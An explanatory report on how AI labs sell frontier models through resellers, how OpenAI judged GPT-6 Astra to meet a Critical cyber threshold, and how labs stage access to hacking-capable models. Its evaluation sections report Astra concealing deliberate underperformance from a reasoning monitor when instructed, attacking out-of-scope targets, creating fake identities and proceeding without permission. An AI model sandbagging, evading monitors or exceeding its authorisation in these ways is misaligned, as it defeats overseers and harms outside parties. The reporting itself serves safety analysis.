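# Staged access to frontier AI models for resellers when a model nears a dangerous cyber capability threshold

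## How frontier models reach users through other companies

In August 2026, programmers using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, could choose among models from several competing laboratories, including OpenAI. A programmer who chose an OpenAI model had an account with Cursor and paid Cursor. Cursor had a contract with OpenAI, so the programmer didn't need one. SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, had recently bought Cursor. If OpenAI's next model were far better at breaking into computer systems than the last one, OpenAI would have to decide whether to offer it through Cursor too.

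Laboratories sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, both directly and through other companies. Customers who buy directly have first-party access, meaning they use the laboratory's own apps or its API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another) under an account with the laboratory. A reseller is any company that passes a laboratory's model on to its own customers, whether as a cloud service, inside a product or through a routing service. Cursor, Amazon and Microsoft are all resellers in this sense. The end user is the person or organisation that ultimately uses the model.

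### The routes

People who use ChatGPT get access to the model directly from OpenAI, which runs it, receives their prompts and can close their accounts. When a company buys ChatGPT for its staff, its administrators may also be able to suspend users and, in the enterprise version, read what they write, under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026).

With the API, the laboratory still runs the model and receives the prompts, but the account holder is often a business that builds the model into a product for its own customers. In that case, the business knows who is using the model, while the laboratory knows only the business.

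Cloud platforms go further and run the model themselves. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AI models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps a separate account for each model provider in every region, and the provider cannot enter it. AWS copies the provider's software into that account and serves customers from the copy, so the provider does not see the logs or prompts. OpenAI tells developers that AWS also controls account access, regional availability and billing for OpenAI's models on Bedrock. Much of the appeal is convenience for existing customers. InfoQ (2026) reported that more than 100,000 organisations already on Bedrock could start using OpenAI's models without a new vendor relationship or billing path.

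Microsoft's Azure works in much the same way for OpenAI's models. Microsoft hosts them in its own environment, apart from OpenAI's services, and OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts. Microsoft says its authorised employees may read content that automated monitoring flags. Anthropic's Claude models reach Azure customers differently. Customers log in and pay through Azure, but Anthropic operates the service and reviews the content that its safety systems flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* (Foundry is the part of Azure that sells AI models). Some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure's machines, but the Fable and Mythos models, which Anthropic singles out for extra safeguards, run only on Anthropic's own.

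The company that bills a customer may not be the one that runs the model. Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions, one managed by Google and one managed by Anthropic. In the Google-managed version, customers send their requests to Google Cloud's own endpoints. Anthropic's commercial terms govern the use, and Google Cloud relies on its own abuse monitoring to enforce them.

Frontier models also reach users through coding tools. In July 2026, GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. GitHub got its OpenAI models from OpenAI and from its own Azure infrastructure, and its Claude models from AWS, Anthropic and Google Cloud. It also ran prompts and answers through its own filters for harmful content. A developer who picks "Claude" in such a tool cannot tell from the name which company's servers will run the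 model.

Two kinds of reseller, routing services and security vendors, are harder to document because their contracts are mostly private. A routing service offers many laboratories' models through a single API and forwards each request to one of them. Its customer may itself be an app with its own users, which puts the end user another step away from the laboratory. A security vendor builds a model into a product that, for example, searches a client's code for flaws, and the client may never learn which model the product uses. The usual arrangement follows from the laboratories' general terms, but a particular contract may differ.

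| Route | Who holds the account | Who runs the model | Which suppliers can see prompts | Who knows the end user | Who can suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own app | End user or employer, with the laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory, and the employer if there is one | Laboratory; employer's administrators |
| Laboratory's API | Developer or business, with the laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory | Account holder | Laboratory; account holder |
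| OpenAI models on Azure | Customer, with Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, for flagged content | Azure customer | Microsoft |
| Claude on Azure | Customer, with Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic, for flagged content | Azure customer | Microsoft or Anthropic |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Customer, with AWS | AWS | AWS's automated systems, for flagged traffic | AWS customer | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Customer, with Google | Google | Google's monitoring systems | Google Cloud customer | Google |
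| Coding tool | User, with the tool; tool, with a laboratory or cloud | Laboratory or cloud | Tool's maker and whoever runs the model | Tool's maker | Tool's maker, for one user; laboratory or cloud, for the whole tool |
| Coding tool with the user's own API key | User, with both the tool and the laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory and tool's maker | Both | Either |
| Routing service | Customer, with the service; service, with a laboratory or cloud | Laboratory or cloud | Routing service and whoever runs the model | Routing service, or only its customer | Routing service; laboratory or cloud |
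| Security vendor's product | Client, with the vendor; vendor, with a laboratory or cloud | Laboratory or cloud | Vendor and whoever runs the model | Vendor | Vendor; laboratory or cloud |

### The contract chain

Each company has a contract with the next that passes duties down the chain, starting with the laboratory's standard terms. Under OpenAI's online Services Agreement (OpenAI, 2025), a customer may not "resell or lease access to its Account" and is responsible for everything that happens under the account, including what end users do through the customer's application. OpenAI (2026) kept the same clauses in the version approved for purchase by the US government. The ban on reselling does not outlaw Cursor, because OpenAI separately permits customers to build its models into their own products and offer those products to end users; an older edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* grants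 that right in its first clause. A company may therefore sell a product that contains the model but not the use of its account. A routing service that does little more than forward requests comes close to reselling access, and would presumably want an agreement of its own.

OpenAI's *Service terms* of November 2026 require API customers to ensure that their end users follow OpenAI's documentation. For one feature, which makes synthetic voices, customers must also impose specific duties on those users, such as keeping any marks of AI origin intact. In the older terms, OpenAI also reserved the right to suspend any single end user. To suspend someone who uses another company's product, either OpenAI or the product's maker has to be able to distinguish that person's traffic from everyone else's.

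OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026) that it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to secure compliance with its terms and make the integration safe at scale. Its contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership and set a maximum notice period. Such clauses matter because a reseller may change owners after a laboratory has chosen it.

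A cloud platform puts another company between the developer and the user. Suppose a small firm uses an OpenAI model through Bedrock to build an assistant for accountants. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the firm is responsible to AWS for whatever the accountants type. AWS runs automated checks for breaches of its own terms and the model provider's. If a check finds a possible breach, AWS may email the firm for an explanation, and it may suspend the firm's access to any model if the firm breaks the terms or fails to reply. AWS knows who the firm is, but only the firm knows who the accountants are. In the ordinary settings, OpenAI sees none of the prompts, even if an accountant has broken its terms.

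### Zero data retention

Under a zero data retention agreement, the company running a model does not store prompts or answers, though each prompt must still reach the computers that process it. Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for these agreements because they must follow confidentiality rules, and resellers ask for them on behalf of all their customers. GitHub, for instance, has zero data retention agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, with exceptions for some features and models.

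AWS's *Data retention* describes an ordered scale of retention modes for Bedrock. Under the lowest, "none", AWS writes nothing to durable storage and shares nothing with the model provider. Under "default", the model's own retention policy applies. A third mode lets AWS keep prompts and answers and have its own staff review them. The customer picks a mode for an account or a project, but each model has a minimum, and Bedrock refuses requests below it. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts "none". Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require the review mode, so a customer who insists on "none" ordinarily cannot use them. For most OpenAI models under the default mode, AWS keeps only traffic flagged by a classifier, a separate automated system that looks for misuse. It keeps this traffic for up to 30 days, although ordinary features that save a conversation for later retrieval may keep more.

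Anthropic set the condition for the Fable models. It uses the term "Covered Models" for models whose abilities call for additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention by default wherever customers use these models, including on other companies' clouds. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

Which company holds the stored text still depends on how customers reach the model. On Bedrock, AWS keeps it and Anthropic does not receive it. For Copilot, GitHub warned customers in July 2026 that Anthropic would retain their prompts to Fable 5. The rules also change quickly. In June 2026 AWS still described a mode in which it shared customers' data with providers that required it. By November that mode remained only as a legacy setting under which AWS shares no data.

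Regulated companies objected to the retention rule, and Anthropic responded with a compromise in September 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. Eligible customers get zero data retention on the Fable models while they wait. Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude extend that option to their own eligible business customers, so resellers can pass on exemptions as well as duties. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

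Exempting customers from data storage does not turn off the checks that run while a model is answering. Anthropic keeps its real-time classifiers on for customers with zero data retention. Microsoft can exempt approved Azure customers from storage and human review, which leaves no record to search afterwards, but its automated systems may still inspect their prompts as they arrive.

### Bring-your-own-key

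An API key is a secret string that identifies an account. With bring-your-own-key, the developer opens an API account with the laboratory and pastes the account's key into the coding tool's settings. The tool uses that key for the developer's requests, and the laboratory bills the developer.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that an OpenAI API key covers supported requests in Cursor's chat and agent functions, but not autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents, or the command-line tool. A ChatGPT subscription does not pay for these requests because OpenAI bills API use separately.

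The legal change is larger than the technical one. The developer becomes OpenAI's own customer, bound directly by OpenAI's terms rather than through Cursor. In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), IDC expects that this could make it easier to trace use to a person and to enforce the terms. The contracts make that a reasonable inference, but IDC offers no measurements to support it. The tool still assembles the request, adding code from the developer's files to the typed question, so its maker can still see what goes out and what comes back.

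### Whether to release, which functions, and through whom

A laboratory makes at least three decisions about releasing a model, and it can make each one differently. News reports often treat them as a single choice between "releasing" the model and "holding it back."

The developer decides whether anyone outside gets the model and which functions they can use, which may differ between customers. In August 2026 Amazon began to offer two cybersecurity models from OpenAI on Bedrock, to eligible customers only. Daybreak Red gives access to a model that OpenAI trained specially for security work. Daybreak Blue gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with safeguards adjusted for defenders. Other Bedrock customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol without that adjustment. Anthropic varies access by model, offering Claude Fable 5.2 generally and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved partners.

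A reseller's platform can also lack functions for reasons unrelated to safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's models on Bedrock lacked several features of the OpenAI API, including the tool for running shell commands and the ability to operate a computer. Both would be useful to an attacker, but OpenAI presented the gaps as ordinary differences between two platforms at an early stage. A missing function is weak evidence of a safety decision unless the lab gives safety as the reason.

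Choosing which resellers get a model is another separate decision. By September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and customers could call it on Bedrock, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Days before the release, OpenAI had announced that Cursor would get no future models. It cited the accountability that came with Astra's growing capabilities, but its main reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. That reason concerned the recipient, so OpenAI could refuse Cursor and still consider the same model fit for Amazon's customers.

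## What it means for a model to near a cyber threshold

OpenAI measures abilities like Astra's against a safety framework, a published policy that sets the safeguards a laboratory must have at each level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields in which a model could help cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each field has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards.

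### High and Critical

OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model might do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (systems with extra defences) or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (flaws that would be useful in a real attack). The main danger at this level is that attackers could run far more of the attacks that already exist.

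A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The zero-day condition concerns software flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about and for which no fix exists. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised control. A model with tools meets this condition if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. The model meets the novel-attack condition if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it "only a high level desired goal".

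These definitions leave room for argument. OpenAI puts no number on "many", for instance, and does not list the systems it counts as critical.

A High model needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, while a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI may release a model at either level once it judges the safeguards sufficient, and it sold a Critical model in September 2026.

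OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restates High and Critical, with small changes in wording, as Tiers 2 and 3 of "cyber offense" risk. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to show regulators how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

### How sure OpenAI has to be

OpenAI may announce that a model "meets" a threshold, that it is treating the model as though it did, or that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. OpenAI claims much more certainty in some of these announcements than in others, but the actions it then takes differ less.

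By late 2025, OpenAI's models were improving quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a test system to retrieve a hidden string. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High cyber threshold.

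GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that the model had reached it. On the same day, it began a trusted access programme, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Trusted access means that a laboratory checks people's identity and intended use before giving them functions it otherwise refuses.

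OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. The governance framework explains the reasoning behind such precautions. Some tests are informative only when a model fails them. A model that can't exploit a flaw after someone has pointed it out is unlikely to find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, but a model that passes this test may or may not have that ability. OpenAI also regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, since better tools or prompts may later improve the same model's performance.

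A model could also do badly on tests on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the release document covering the model's tests and safeguards, describes a test in which OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. The test shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Still, a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence that it is below a threshold.

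On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and said it had not classified Astra as Critical.

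OpenAI nevertheless immediately restricted network and tool access for its more capable models, strengthened the encryption of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of these jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, a pause it linked both to Astra and to the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models had broken into an outside company's systems.

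Under OpenAI's framework, nearing a threshold has consequences before anyone has established that the model has crossed it. OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", and its warning about Critical models also covers models it only forecasts will become Critical.

A laboratory can decide who will receive a model before it has finished assessing what the model can do. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, after more tests, it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Four days earlier, when OpenAI announced that Cursor would get no future models, its published position was still that Astra might be Critical.

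### The evidence for Astra

OpenAI itself ran most of the tests behind the designation. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug, the change that fixed it and ordinary debugging tools, and must then write an exploit. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution", which means an attacker can run any instructions on the machine. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any of them reaches arbitrary code execution.

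Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. This is less impressive than it sounds because the flaws were public and descriptions of them may have been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI warns that the results may be inflated. The benchmark also gives the model the location of each flaw, which is much of what a model must find for itself under the zero-day condition. V8 on its own also lacks some of the protections of a complete browser.

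To deal with the contamination, OpenAI built a second version, called an internal port, with 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved arbitrary code execution on these at a much higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. Astra also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an exploit. That exploit is better evidence for Critical than the perfect score, since Astra could not have memorised a zero-day. The published results reflect Daybreak Blue access, with safeguards adjusted for defenders, so they do not show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

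OpenAI's security experts supervised the most direct test of the zero-day condition. They gave Astra two widely used, hardened targets, a browser and the core of an operating system, and asked it to find unknown flaws and break in. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of the task. The experts could watch for safety and check the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research, which human researchers working with AI normally do.

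In the browser test, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the protections in the official release, and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. When the browser opened an HTML file, the finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to develop an exploit that gave an ordinary user's account full control. An attacker would need some access to the machine before using this exploit. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the products' names, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

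Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tested Astra separately, but OpenAI published the results in its system card. The table shows two of Irregular's test suites alongside two of OpenAI's.

| Test | Task | Run by | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Break into software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |
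| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks, with credit for at least one success | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In FrontierCyber, Astra found zero-day flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let a person without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

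That finding seems at odds with OpenAI's two successes against hardened software. Differences in the test set-ups may explain some of the gap. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and more than a day to work, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. Irregular's hardest targets may also have been harder. Together, the results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without help, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the designation refers to "many well-protected systems", which follows the zero-day condition but is worded a little more loosely.

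OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company use judgement to decide whether a model has reached a cyber threshold. Test scores inform the decision, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A laboratory that grades its own model might be biased for or against a Critical rating, because the rating brings delay and expense but also draws attention to how powerful the model is.

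In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that in simulations a version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, although nobody had asked it to. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a security company, describes independent evaluations in which the model created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then carried on without receiving it. The Critical threshold depends on what a model can do, so these results do not bear on it in the way the browser exploit does. They matter for the safeguards, which have to cover attacks the model starts as well as those a customer requests.

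### Anthropic and Google

The other two large American laboratories set their thresholds differently. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic listed cyber operations among the abilities it meant to investigate, and committed to considering tiered access or phased release for models that were strong in them. It did not set a level of ability that would trigger either measure.

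Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the revision rolled back an earlier commitment to pause training if a model outgrew the company's ability to control it. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic still limited Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for hacking at the time, to selected organisations. Its public explanation of a later release suggests that this was discretionary, though it looks like the effect of a threshold. When Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, its product head Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". She was describing a choice about that release, so her comment isn't evidence that the policy required Anthropic to restrict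 the earlier model.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, includes a threshold for cyberattacks. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but they are not equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps attackers carry out high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A model that only assists human hackers could therefore reach it, whereas both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical require a model that works largely alone. Once a model reaches a relevant level, Google reviews the case for its safety before launching it externally.

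A cloud platform that sells models from all three companies cannot tell which model is the most dangerous by comparing their ratings. It also cannot assume that a model without a cyber rating is weak at hacking, because the developer may not have set a cyber threshold.

### From threshold to access rule

A threshold requires the laboratory to find safeguards. The laboratory may choose to limit who can use the model, but the threshold does not itself require that limit.

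At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, uses a staff report on what a model can do to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. If the group decides that it has, it needs a second report on how the proposed release could lead to severe harm, which safeguards would prevent that harm and how well they work. For Astra, OpenAI considered scenarios such as an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars.

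To show that it has dealt with misuse, OpenAI must cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of the following claims:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands attempts to trick it.
- **Usage monitoring:** people or automated systems will stop misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people or organisations that get the model will not use it in a way that risks severe harm.

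Under the framework, one claim can be enough for a given route. A laboratory fully confident in its model's refusals could, on paper, sell a Critical model to anyone. If it had little confidence in them, it would have to rely on choosing its customers well.

OpenAI combined these approaches for Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow within days. For these later users, OpenAI relied on refusals and monitoring. It reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, so the Critical designation led to a lasting restriction on those functions but only a short delay for most customers.

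To support trust-based access, OpenAI says it can release a model to gradually wider groups, check customers' identities, rely on established relationships, and keep banned users from opening new accounts. It can also vary the terms for different recipients, such as by capping their usage. In a plan for national cyber defence, OpenAI adds that its access tiers depend on trust, "mission need" and defensive impact. The tiers range from ordinary users who want to secure their own code to organisations able to protect many others.

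The *Preparedness Framework* never mentions resellers. It refers to "the actors who gain access to the model", which for a coding tool could mean the tool's maker, its customers or both. If the maker is reliable but has never checked who its users are, the framework allows OpenAI either to base its trust on the maker's reputation or to decide that the unknown users are the actors who matter.

Two other passages could apply to resellers. In the governance framework, OpenAI commits to considering a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards, which would naturally include sales through other companies. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model can require a new assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are letting customers retrain the model, publishing its weights and adding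 major features. Adding a reseller, or a change in an existing reseller's ownership, might also qualify, but OpenAI lists neither.

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks contains a rule for choosing between resellers. Nor does Anthropic's 2024 commitment to consider tiered access, or Google's pre-launch review. A laboratory therefore has to choose using criteria that the thresholds don't specify.

The largest of these is the standard for safeguards. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it decides what is sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this wording is vague enough to fit any level of dangerous capability. The objection is fair for the general standard. The framework also gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but only as illustrations and only for High models.

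There was even less guidance for Critical models. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model. On 18 August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical, it was still promising a revision. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI describes the protections around Astra and judges them sufficient for release, but cites no published standard for Critical safeguards that readers could use to check that judgement.

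OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, determine that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Even then, its safeguards must remain stricter than the competitor's. The safeguards OpenAI requires of itself, and perhaps of its resellers, can therefore depend partly on what its competitors have done.

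OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and if it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose different release conditions, which could include excluding a particular reseller. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members and may decide without them, although the board of directors can reverse a decision. These rules allowed OpenAI to supply Astra to Amazon and refuse future models to Cursor, and would also have allowed it to supply both.

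## The forms that staged access takes

With staged access, a laboratory releases a model, or some of its functions, to selected recipients first and to others later. OpenAI made the practice widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and false news, so it published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and looked for misuse in between. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and its release is not evidence about frontier models. Anyone could download and keep a published version, so OpenAI could delay access but not revoke it.

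Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers keep a model on computers they control and let people use it through an interface, so that they can refuse requests, switch off functions and close accounts. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino, Labrador and colleagues, 2025) applied similar thinking to hacking and proposed "differential access", which favours defenders and sets tighter limits on more dangerous capabilities. A defender who has a strong model first can find and fix a flaw before an attacker with a similar model exploits it.

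In 2026 laboratories put these ideas into practice in four ways. They gave a whole model only to a few organisations, or offered verified users a version that refuses fewer requests. They sold one model to many customers with strong safeguards and to a few with weaker ones. They also released the same product through different routes on different dates. A laboratory can combine these methods. OpenAI, for example, restricted Astra's hacking functions and staggered its release dates.

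### A whole model for a few organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, and wanted the people who maintain important software to fix its flaws first.

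Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. It added industries such as power, water and healthcare, which had little representation in the original group.

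Anthropic chose partners mainly by how much harm a successful attack on their code would do. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements before they got the model. Many organisations could make a case on those grounds, and Anthropic gave no method for ranking them. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access.

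Recipients could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Several launch partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and the security vendor CrowdStrike, were resellers, but Anthropic described their role as using the model in their own defensive work. It first announced in August that partners would build a Mythos model into products for their customers.

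In July, Google DeepMind (2026) reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap model for finding and fixing flaws, for governments and trusted partners, who would use it inside CodeMender, a Google security tool. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out that Google had published no selection criteria or general release date. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes a broader scheme, the Fairwind Program, for a "trusted group" of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies.

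Google also limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Argon is a general-purpose model, so the limit also affected customers who wanted it for work unrelated to security.

### A version that refuses less

Defenders and attackers often make the same requests, such as asking a model to find vulnerabilities in code, so a model that refuses every suspicious request also refuses a lot of legitimate work. To address this, OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, which checks the person as well as the request. OpenAI kept even more permissive models for a separate, invitation-only programme and set aside $10 million in API credits for defenders.

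OpenAI then released a series of models for these users. GPT-5.4-Cyber came in April, according to the news site Claw Times, which relied on reporting by MacRumors. For the next generation, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it reserved for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. Daybreak, the programme that brought these offerings together, launched in June, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

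Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still ran into frequent refusals. On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. Systems outside OpenAI's models screen requests and block some of them, and the models' own training leads them to refuse others. Daybreak Blue removes the outside blocks from a general model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The specialised models in Daybreak Red include GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training that makes it refuse less.

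The model's own refusals mattered far more for advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for techniques such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI designed the test, and TechRadar could not verify the results. Because OpenAI tested only advanced requests, the figures may understate how much Blue helps with everyday work such as analysing malware.

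GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at finding zero-days and judging how serious they were, but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, perhaps because its reports were sometimes too short. OpenAI rated both models High rather than Critical. Red access therefore permits a user to do much more, with a model that is only somewhat more skilled.

Both individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use, limits them to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders and Red for teams whose authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research or simulated attacks. Its announcement does not include the number of recipients or a list of the evidence that applicants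 need.

Anthropic publishes much more detailed criteria for a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. It originally had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic added Mythos and introduced three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) defines as follows.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
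|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

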